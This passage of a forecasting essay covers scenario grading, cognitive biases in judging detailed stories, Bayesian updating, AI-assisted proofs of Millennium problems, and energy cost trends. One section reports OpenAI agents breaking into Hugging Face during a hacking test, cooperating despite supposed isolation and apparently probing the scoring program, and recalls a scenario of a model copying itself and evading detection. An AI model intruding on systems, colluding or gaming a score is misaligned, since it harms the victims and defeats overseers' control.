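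The time horizon at the end of 2026 will be a poor test of the scenario, because the group's two models imply very different values for it. In the model that accompanied the scenario, a typical path at the story's speed reaches a time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) at 80% success by then. Mythos had a time horizon of 3.1 hours in March, so reaching 120 hours would take 5.3 doublings in nine months, or one every seven or eight weeks, which is much faster than METR's steepest trend. In the group's newer model, the same story implies a time horizon of about a year, roughly 17 times as long. A miss on either figure would therefore leave the authors room to argue that the story is still on track.

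The authors are also grading themselves. One reader complained that they announced a lead of up to two months without saying who was ahead, and that their prediction of "frequently" updated models could mean almost anything. An outside check is less favourable. The slow growth Naam found on OpenAI's real research tasks also falls well short of the scenario.

### Why detail makes a forecast more believable

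Marcus wrote that there was "some very small probability" of events going exactly as the scenario described. He was right, but the same is true of any detailed story, including one in which AI progress stalls. Suppose a story contains five details, each with a 60% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The first two have a 36% chance of both being true, and all five have only about an 8% chance.

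But readers often find a story more believable as it gains detail. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely than the first. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

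Critics have suggested that some students took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is less open to this objection, because each participant saw only one version. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. Although the two events together are less likely than the suspension alone, their average estimate was more than three times as high, because the invasion gave participants a reason for the suspension.

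People make this error less often when they think in numbers of cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did so. A reader of *AI 2027* can imagine 100 futures, estimate in how many China nationalises its AI research, and then estimate how many of those also match the rest of the story.

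Listing the parts of an event also makes it seem more likely. In *Support theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The list brought to mind causes that the general phrase had not. Both descriptions cover the same deaths, so the 58% may have been too low or the 73% too high. In the Istanbul experiment, by contrast, the extra detail ruled out some futures and should have lowered the estimate.

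A long scenario can produce both effects. Its details make the exact path less likely but easier to believe. It also describes ways AI could advance quickly, while leaving futures in which progress stalls as an undescribed "everything else". In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed how little weight people give to such a remainder. They asked people to judge how likely various causes were to stop a car from starting. When several major causes were deleted from the list, participants should have raised the probability of "all other problems" to about 47%, but they raised it only to 14%. The best remedy is to write rival stories in equal detail, and *AI 2027* planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives.

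### Why details surprise people afterwards

Almost everything that happens is improbable if described exactly enough. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a tiny probability, yet nobody is surprised by the order they get, so low probability alone cannot explain surprise.

Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren distinguished surprise from low probability in *Surprises: low probabilities or high contrasts?* (2003). In one experiment, people read about a runner named Erik near the end of a 5,000-metre race. Some read that he was in a large pack with all the other runners, and others that he was second, behind a single leader who had broken away. The second group gave Erik a better chance of winning, since he had only one person to overtake, but also said that his victory would surprise them more. It would contrast with the clear expectation that the leader would win, whereas no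 particular result stood out when all the runners were in a pack.

Meadhbh Foster and Mark Keane offered another explanation in *Why some surprises are more surprising than others* (2015). Across eight experiments with short stories, the best predictor of surprise was how hard people found the outcome to explain. People were less surprised when they had a partial explanation, and more surprised when they had to find three explanations instead of one.

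A forecaster can therefore expect an event and still feel surprised by how it happens, because she has no explanation ready for the details. This fits Amodei's remark that events came with more "detail and color" than the trend. But the participants in these experiments judged short invented stories, and none had spent years forecasting the event, so applying their results to Amodei is a plausible guess.

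After the event, memory distorts the forecast in the opposite direction. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people a passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won said the passage made a victory 57% likely. Groups given a false result also rated that result as more likely. Being told a result changed which facts people considered relevant, and most were unaware of its influence. In a later experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as though they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated the probability they would have given it.

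### Updating on the event

Someone who wants to learn from an event has to compare how strongly rival views predicted it. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.4 on one view and 0.05 on another. On both views, if the event happens, it has a 0.001 chance of happening exactly as it did. The probability of the event with all its details is then 0.0004 on the first view and 0.00005 on the second. The evidence favours the first view by eight to one with or without the details, because both views give the details the same probability.

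In general, with *E* for the event and *D* for its details,

new odds = old odds × *P*(*E* | first view) / *P*(*E* | second view) × *P*(*D* | *E*, first view) / *P*(*D* | *E*, second view).

The exact outcome had a one in 2,500 chance under the first view and one in 20,000 under the second, so it was eight times as likely under the first. A person who gave the first view a 20% chance before the event, and the second 80%, should now give the first 67%. Someone who started at 50% should now be at 89%. It would be a mistake to abandon the first view because the exact outcome was so unlikely under it, or to count every vivid detail as further confirmation.

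Hindsight can weaken the lesson unless the probabilities were written down beforehand. If learning the outcome raises the odds for both remembered probabilities by the same factor as it did for the British victory in Fischhoff's study, the 0.4 becomes 0.64 and the 0.05 becomes 0.12. The evidence then seems to favour the first view by only about five to one.

Some results that look impressive do not help decide between the two views, because both predicted them. Epoch AI mentions Lifland and the AI company Mechanize, who disagree about when human-level AI will come. A high benchmark score that both expected should not count as evidence for either side.

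#### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. One view is that training capable agents to maximise a score produces agents that break rules to raise it, which would have made such an event fairly likely. A rival view is that agents mostly stay within the limits developers set, and that serious break-ins come from people who misuse agents.

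A fair test needs an event stated in general terms, such as an AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems by the end of 2026 without anyone telling it to. Suppose the two views gave this 0.4 and 0.05. The table adds invented probabilities for some details, given that a break-in happened:

| Detail | View that expects rule-breaking | View that expects agents to stay within limits | Effect on the odds |
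| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The victim was Hugging Face | 5% | 5% | None |
| It happened in July | 10% | 10% | None |
| Many supposedly isolated agents cooperated | 30% | 10% | Multiplies them by 3 |
| It happened during a hacking test, not in ordinary use | 50% | 80% | Multiplies them by 0.6 |

If the details are independent, all the evidence together favours the view that predicts rule-breaking by about 15 to one, instead of eight to one. The cooperation between agents supports that view. The setting counts a little against it, because a test that invites hacking is where someone with the opposite view would most expect an accident. The victim and the month may be the most memorable parts of the news, but they should not change anyone's mind.

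Which details matter depends on the disagreement. METR investigated the attack and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. This finding is strong evidence about why agents break rules, whether to raise scores or to gain power and independence, but much weaker evidence about whether they can break into a well-defended company.

Describing the event too broadly loses information. People on both sides might give a 95% chance to "some security incident involving AI" in 2026, so such an incident would favour neither view. Adding neutral details, such as the month, doesn't affect the comparison, although it makes the event look very surprising. Choosing the description after the event is risky because each side then knows which one favours its view.

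Forecasts recorded beforehand help only a little here. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that its latest model might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped. The scenario anticipated the danger, though it placed it six months after the real break-in, and it described an ability while leaving open whether the model would use it. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that AI seemed very good at helping people hack, but that it was unclear how good it was on its own. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) made a rival prediction that "nothing particularly scary" would happen by the end of 2027, apart from the kind of hype-driven scare already familiar in 2025. Its author and a critic could easily disagree about whether the intrusion contradicts that prediction.

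None of the three gave a probability for a break-in by an AI agent, so the eight-to-one ratio only illustrates how to calculate the update. Nobody can tell from these records how large the real update should be.

### Has AI solved a major mathematics problem?

Forecasts about mathematics are more precise, but even there, two questions that seem to be about the same event can have different answers. In autumn 2026, AI contributed to proofs of two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems.

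OpenAI announced on 8 September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, while a few mathematicians coordinated the process without shaping the mathematics. Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it. Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*, citing the BBC, reports that nobody had yet verified it to the standard of the later Riemann proof. Some people also claimed that OpenAI had relied on other researchers' work more than it admitted.

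On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He developed it with Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. They certified the theorem's statement as well as the proof, because a computer can confirm a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. According to Port, Alpöge supplied the initial strategy and Claude later found several crucial steps.

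The two results fare differently under the resolution criteria that forecasters had used. The first question below comes from the expert panel, with its wording in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The second is from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), and the third is the prediction-market question *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*

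| What has to happen | Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | Riemann, Alpöge and Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI solves a problem or substantially assists in solving it | Yes, if the proof is correct | Yes |
| AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Not yet | Probably not, even after publication |
| A peer-reviewed paper or the Clay institute's acceptance shows that an AI system generated the proof | Not yet | Not yet, and Alpöge's part may rule it out |

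The Riemann proof is certified, but a person helped steer it. OpenAI's proof may not have needed such help, but it hasn't been fully validated. Forecasters who expected a mathematician and an AI system to succeed together can already claim to be right. Those who expected AI to succeed alone must wait for people to check OpenAI's work.

Strict criteria can lead a confident forecaster to give a low probability. Imagine a forecaster who in 2025 gave a 50% chance that AI would help to produce a correct proof by 2030. If it did, she thought there was a 60% chance that a journal would publish the proof in time and, if it was published, a 40% chance that judges would consider the AI independent. She should have answered 50% to the panel's question for 2030 and 12% to a question with all three conditions. Someone comparing the two answers might think they came from two people with opposite views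 of AI. The median forecast on the Metaculus question was December 2035, and the question's wording may explain part of the gap between it and more optimistic forecasts.

Most forecasts were nevertheless too low or too late on any reasonable reading. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of this kind around 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. If the panel's wording applies, the Riemann proof gives his forecast a Brier score of 0.86. The Riemann proof also settles the specialists' low forecast for 2030, whatever the verdict on OpenAI's proof.

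A forecaster can also be right about an event and wrong about a detail they chose to include. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this as false, and the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. But he was closer to what happened than someone who expected AI to take until the 2050s. If he had also given a probability that any AI system would solve one by the end of 2026, readers could tell how much of his error came from specifying the model and the year.

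isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, asked a question whose answer may depend on the order in which mathematicians accept the two proofs. Forecasters put the chance at 38%. If OpenAI's proof counts as the next solution, the answer is fairly clearly yes. If the Riemann proof comes first, someone has to decide whether Claude or Alpöge solved it.

The Clay institute has the same difficulty. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute wrote the prize's rules "in a pre-AI era" and had not decided whether to give Alpöge the money, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules also require publication followed by two years of scrutiny. If a journal publishes either proof in 2028, the institute cannot consider a prize before 2030, so a forecasting question tied to the prize could resolve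 as "no" for 2029 even though the proof dates from 2026. Forecasters can avoid this by asking separately when AI will produce a proof and when mathematicians will accept it.

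## Solar power and batteries: expert judgement against cost trends

Forecasts of AI seldom go back more than ten years, but energy specialists have been predicting costs for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and at $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year on average. If specialists have useful knowledge of an industry that can't be inferred from its past prices, their forecasts should be more accurate than an extension of the price trend.

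### Two rules for falling costs

The simpler rule is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Researchers call it Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. A cost that falls by 10% a year halves about every six and a half years.

Theodore Wright proposed the other rule in 1936, in a study of the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant share each time cumulative production doubles, where cumulative production is everything the industry has ever made. If *L* is that share, *C*₀ today's cost and *X*₀ today's cumulative production, the cost at a later cumulative production *X* is

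*C* = *C*₀ × (*X* / *X*₀)^(−*b*), with *b* = −log₂(1 − *L*).

Suppose, for example, that a battery pack costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage today and that this cost falls by 28% per doubling, which makes *b* about 0.47:

| Cumulative production | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Years needed if production doubles every 2 years | Years needed if it doubles every 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's level | $100 | 0 | 0 |
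| 2 times | $72 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 times | $52 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 times | $37 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 times | $27 | 8 | 16 |

The cost falls by 15% a year in the faster case and 8% in the slower one. A forecaster using Wright's law therefore also has to predict production to estimate when the cost will reach a given level. If a government subsidy makes production grow faster, costs should fall faster under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

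In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, fitting each rule to the data available up to a past year and comparing its predictions with what happened later. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that relied only on the current year's production did worse over short periods. One that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

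The two leading rules did about equally well because cumulative production grew by a roughly constant factor each year in almost every case. When production grows this way, a constant fall in cost per doubling of production is also a constant fall per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging their forecasts would remove little of the error. In the 2013 study, forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

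### How specialists compared with the rules

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared both rules with forecasts from expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of possible future costs with probabilities attached. They had forecasts and actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. They also made forecasts with four statistical methods, some based on time and others on installed capacity, starting from various past years.

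CMCC, a climate research centre linked to one of the researchers, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the statistical methods' 90% intervals contained the 2019 cost much more often than the specialists' did. The statistical methods' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

Both approaches underestimated progress: their median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. This is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it may seem. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the technologies were independent, at least five of the six would be too high 11% of the time. The technologies were not independent, since government policies and market changes lowered the cost of several at once. The forecasts also covered ten years at most, and some specialists'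 ranges included the outcome. Meng and colleagues therefore did not conclude that statistical methods are better in general.

When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, specialists generally gave narrower ranges than the statistical methods. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts have often found specialists seriously overconfident. A specialist can explain why the next improvement to a solar cell will work, but may find it harder to imagine improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

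Social pressure may also make experts' forecasts too cautious. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that specialists "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that much. This pressure doesn't affect a rule fitted to past prices. AI company leaders may face the opposite pressure, since bold forecasts attract investors.

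Overly pessimistic forecasts may also slow a technology's progress. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a study of battery-powered lorries, argues that underestimating the lorries makes policy uncertain, which harms investment and innovation in them and their chargers.

The falling cost of wind power surprised most specialists, though extending the trend would not have helped much. In 2015, Berkeley Lab, an American laboratory, surveyed 163 leading wind specialists for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*. It later acknowledged in *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* that most of them had not anticipated how quickly costs would fall over the next five years. It also estimated that the cost of onshore wind power fell by 35% to 46% per doubling in that period, two to four times the long-term rate. Someone who had applied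 Wright's law with the old rate would therefore also have predicted costs that were too high.

### Published projections for solar power

Governments and companies often rely on projections from large models of the energy system instead of asking specialists directly. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that model climate policy. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

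After ten years, a cost that falls 2.6% a year is at 77% of its starting level, one that falls 6% a year is at 54%, and one that falls 15% a year is at 20%. The average projection for 2020 was therefore almost four times the actual cost, and even the most optimistic was at least 2.7 times the actual cost.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also projected solar costs that proved consistently too high. The IEA and the modelling teams underestimated how much solar capacity people would install. Way and colleagues found that both projected mature technologies, such as fossil fuels, more accurately.

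Modellers usually call these figures "projections" rather than forecasts. The IEA publishes several scenarios, with names such as "Stated Policies" and "Net Zero Emissions", each of which depends on what governments do. If governments then adopt stronger policies, a projection that assumed existing ones was not necessarily wrong. But policy changes explain only part of the error in solar projections, because Way and colleagues found that projected costs were too high even in the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and fastest innovation. Users also need some idea of what is likely to happen. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that some modellers do try to make realistic projections, but these often fail too.

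Many of the models already contained Wright's law, but their builders overrode it with floor costs, below which a technology's cost could never fall, and limits on how quickly the technology could spread. Some restraint was reasonable, because without such limits the cheapest plan in a model can be to build solar power faster than anyone could physically install it. But actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. A floor that is too high also causes a model to project too little solar installation, which under Wright's law keeps the projected cost high.

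Many projections are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries, according to *Clean technology cost projections*, a dataset that includes IEA outlooks going back to 2001. By contrast, Way and colleagues report that a forecast of 2020 solar costs made in 2010 with a simple version of Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the models' projections from that time. One successful forecast could be luck, and solar power is the technology for which Wright's law has become best known.

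The same researchers did much of the work on these methods. Way co-wrote both the comparison with specialists and the study of solar projections, and Doyne Farmer worked on the solar study and on the tests with Nagy and with Lafond. They had reason to hope that their methods would do well. However, Nagy and colleagues put their data online, so others can repeat the hindcasts.

Hindcasts of Wright's law also use information that a real forecaster wouldn't have. Way and colleagues fitted the law to past data on solar power, wind and batteries, then supplied the capacity that people later installed. Most outcomes fell within its 95% intervals, but a forecaster at the time would have had to guess that capacity, and the IEA and the modelling teams guessed too low. Moore's law doesn't need this information, so its results are a fairer comparison with specialists' forecasts.

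### Learning a forecast range from past technologies

Farmer and Lafond worked out how wide the range around a cost trend should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock, starting from the previous year's level. An unusually expensive year therefore raises the forecast for every later year. If costs instead returned to a fixed trend line after each shock, long-range forecasts would be much more certain.

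Let *μ* be the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, *K* the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and *m* the number of yearly changes on record. The median forecast for *τ* years ahead is today's cost multiplied by e^(*μτ*). On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of its error is about

*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. A small error in the drift has little effect on a forecast for next year but a large effect on one for 20 years ahead. A longer record makes the estimate more accurate.

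Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with about 6,400 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon in the way they expected, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction, so they cancelled out less often than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with a single value for all the technologies, chosen to match the hindcast errors.

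For solar modules, *μ* was −0.10, *K* was 0.15 and *m* was 33. With the correction, a forecast starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt gives these results:

| Year | Median forecast | 80% interval | Factor either side of the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.61 to $0.90 | 1.2 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.27 to $0.91 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.12 to $0.77 | 2.5 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.04 to $0.56 | 3.8 |

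Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without their correction for links between cost shocks in neighbouring years, the estimate would have been about 1%. Solar power's own record showed almost no such link, so a forecaster who studied only solar power would have been too confident. Farmer and Lafond also used data on chemicals, memory chips and other products, which made their forecast range more realistic.

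The method would have allowed reasonably well for the fast decline that the modelling teams missed. A cost that falls 15% a year is at 20% of its starting level after ten years, which is within the ten-year interval above of 14% to 93%. The comparison is rough, because the 15% is for whole solar systems between 2010 and 2020, while the table covers modules from 2013.

Across all 53 technologies, trend forecasts were not consistently too high or too low over periods of up to 11 years. Over longer periods, costs fell slightly more slowly than the trend predicted, but in the comparison with specialists, they had mostly fallen faster than predicted. A forecaster who moved every date earlier because of the energy results would probably make her long-range forecasts for other technologies worse.

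### Nuclear power and the choice of technologies

Nuclear and solar power both came into use in the 1950s, but the cost of American nuclear electricity generally rose, by a factor of two or three. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that for several decades, forecasts of this cost were too low by a factor of about three. Specialists were too pessimistic about solar power and too optimistic about nuclear power, so a general dislike of bold forecasts explains neither error. Some forecasters also have an interest in seeing a project approved.

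Once nuclear power's costs had started to rise, a rule fitted to its own record would have predicted further rises. But it would have been a mistake to assume in 1956 that its cost would fall because new technologies get cheaper. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide from burning fuel, for example, has become no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in climate technology also expected more progress than there was.

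This matters for the hindcasts because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. They say clearly that they wanted to study improving technologies, but they used each technology's full record to decide which ones qualified. A forecaster in an early year could not have known which would later pass that test. Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out various data made little difference to their basic results.

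Even the original collection probably contains too many successes. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten consecutive years of data on both its cost and its production. A product that failed after four years could not qualify, and few people collect statistics on products that hardly anyone buys.

A forecaster can allow for this with a simple calculation. Suppose that one in five new technologies has a cost that falls by about 10% a year, that the costs of the other four have no trend, and that yearly shocks are independent and as large as those for solar modules. She sees a new technology whose cost has fallen by an average of 10% a year for five years. That record is about three times as likely for an improving technology as for one with no trend, so the probability that this one is improving rises from 20% to 43%. Her best estimate of the future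 fall is then about 4% a year, whereas a forecaster who had studied only successes would expect 10%. After 33 years with the same average, she could be almost certain that the trend was real. The one-in-five share is invented, but any small share gives a similar result.

Wright's law is also harder to apply to young technologies. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Forecasters have to decide whether a manufacturer learns from all electrolysers ever built or mainly from those of the same design or from the same region. Each choice is defensible, but they produce very different cost projections, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of production.

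Specialists may be more useful here if researchers ask them about a technology's design instead of its cost. They know a design well enough to judge its complexity, but they find it hard to estimate how quickly its cost will fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each one has to be adapted to its site. Researchers then estimate the rate of cost decline from data on earlier technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

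### How far the results apply to AI

None of these studies tested forecasts of AI models, but some included computer hardware. Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve in the same way as many other products, only faster. This differs from the view of Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, whom they quote as saying in 2010 that exponential improvement is rare and that information technology had "spoiled and deeply confused" people. Their finding is a reason to start a forecast about computing with its past trend.

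However, they also cite evidence that information technology has improved at an increasing rate over very long periods, so a constant rate may hold only for a few decades. Faster improvement also comes with larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that the cost of reading DNA fell by more than half each year on average, but with shocks so large that an 80% interval for one year ahead would run from about a third of the forecast cost to three times it. For solar modules, the factor was 1.2 instead of three.

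These results concern the cost of a unit that stays roughly the same, such as a watt of solar capacity. Nagy and colleagues point out that no single number describes a computer's performance, and they excluded technologies without a consistent unit. AI doubling times come from a much shorter record and from sets of tasks that have changed, so forecasters cannot directly apply the solar ranges to them. They would first need many AI series measured in consistent units, including series for methods that researchers have abandoned.

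## Managers, employees and programmers forecasting their own work

The energy specialists whose forecasts were often less accurate than simple cost trends were predicting a whole industry. Managers and employees are closer to what they predict and know things that price records don't contain, such as which project is in trouble. But they may know their own plan so well that they forget to check how similar plans turned out.

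In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of forecasting. People who take the inside view reason from their plan, including its steps, staff and foreseeable obstacles, while people who take the outside view start from the results of similar past cases and then consider what is special about this one. If a team adds up the remaining work on a product and gets eight months, but the company's last ten products took a median of 14 months, then eight months is the inside-view estimate and 14 is the outside-view estimate. The inside view tends to be too optimistic because a plan includes only the problems someone has thought of.

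### Finance chiefs and stock-market returns

Every quarter between June 2001 and March 2011, researchers at Duke University asked American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, what the S&P 500 share index would return over the next year. Each executive gave a best estimate and an 80% interval, with a one-in-ten chance of a return below it and the same chance of one above it. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), analysed 13,346 of these forecasts from 40 surveys and found that only 36% of the intervals contained the actual return.

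Returns fell below the executives' intervals about as often as above them, so excessive optimism alone does not explain the misses. The executives did better in calm markets, but even between June 2003 and November 2006, only 59% of their intervals contained the actual return. Everyone who answered the same survey was predicting the same return, so the 13,346 forecasts cover only about ten separate years, including the crash of 2008. Ben-David and his co-authors allowed for overlapping results and still found a gap between confidence and accuracy far too large to be chance.

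An outside view would have helped a great deal. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, intervals that contain the outcome 36% of the time need to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time. The market's own history suggests almost the same correction:

| Source of the 80% interval | Low | High | Width in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executives' average answer | −2.7% | 11.8% | 14.5 |
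| The same answer, 2.7 times as wide | −17% | 22% | 39 |
| Actual yearly returns, 1950 to 2011 | −13.4% | 28.8% | 42.2 |

An executive in 2001 could have looked up the previous 50 years, but nobody could have calculated the second row then, and the third row includes the years of the surveys. Only 3.4% of the executives gave intervals as wide as the historical one.

Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the narrow intervals. Executives in one survey estimated, without a calculator, how many years $1 would take to become $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of them said between 19 and 21. Those who were further off did not give narrower intervals. A leader can therefore understand exponential growth well and still be far too sure of where it will lead.

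Finance chiefs may also be overconfident about their own companies, where they have inside knowledge that they lack about the stock market as a whole. In 2007 the researchers asked 331 of them for similar intervals on the returns from their companies' new investments. The answers implied a standard deviation of only 5.3 percentage points a year, compared with 36.5 for the return on capital at public companies. This is weaker evidence than the stock-market result, because the researchers could not observe how the investments turned out. However, executives who gave narrow intervals for the market also tended to give narrow ones for their own projects.

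*The Persistence of Miscalibration* reports that finance chiefs widen their intervals after a miss, but too little, because they started out so confident. Overconfidence may also affect how much companies invest. Ben-David and his co-authors found that companies whose finance chiefs gave narrower long-term intervals invested somewhat more, but could not establish which caused which. A company that orders computing capacity a year ahead, as Anthropic did, depends heavily on the width of such intervals.

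### Company-specific and external knowledge

In *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012) compared managers' forecasts of their companies' annual earnings per share with those of outside analysts. Analysts were more accurate when a company's earnings moved with economy-wide factors such as national output and energy costs, while managers had the advantage in company-specific matters, where the result depended on their own actions.

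A simple model shows how the advantage can switch sides. Let *c* be a forecaster's typical error about the company itself, *e* her typical error about the economy, and *b* how strongly the company's earnings respond to the economy. If the two errors are independent, her typical error overall is

√(*c*² + (*b* × *e*)²).

Suppose a manager's forecasts are off by 4 percentage points for her company and 10 for the economy, while an analyst's are off by 8 for the company and 6 for the economy. The last column below combines the manager's knowledge of the company with the analyst's forecast for the economy.

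| Response to the economy (*b*) | Manager's error | Analyst's error | Error when they combine their knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 12.6 |

The manager's forecast is more accurate than the analyst's when the company depends little on the economy, but less accurate when it depends on it heavily. Combining what each knows best gives a more accurate forecast than either makes alone in every row of the table. Averaging their final forecasts would lose some of this benefit, because the average would include the manager's poor view of the economy.

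However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) describes a later study in which managers' forecasts became more accurate relative to analysts' during downturns. The proposed explanation is that managers can better judge how a downturn will affect their own earnings, which in the model above means they know *b* better than analysts do. An error in *b* matters little when the economy barely changes, but in a deep recession it can matter more than an error about the recession's size. So analysts' advantage with economy-wide causes may shrink when those causes are strongest.

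For an AI company, the company-specific part of a forecast includes when its next model will finish training and what the company will charge. The external part includes how quickly other firms change their working habits, which Altman says OpenAI misjudged. A forecaster could use the leaders' estimates for the company-specific part and ask people who study the company's customers about the external part.

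### Employees betting on their own company

Employees often know about problems that never reach their leaders, because people don't like to bring bad news to the boss. A prediction market lets employees share what they know through the price of a contract that pays one unit if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.70 implies about a 70% chance that the event will happen.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied such markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, an unnamed producer of basic materials. Details are in an earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013):

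| Company | Period | Markets | Traders | Mean squared error compared with the company's experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 2005 to 2007 | 270 | 1,465 | About 27% lower |
| Ford | 2010 | 149 | 902 | About 26% lower |
| Third firm | 2008 to 2013 | 1,345 | 57 | About 8% to 9% lower |

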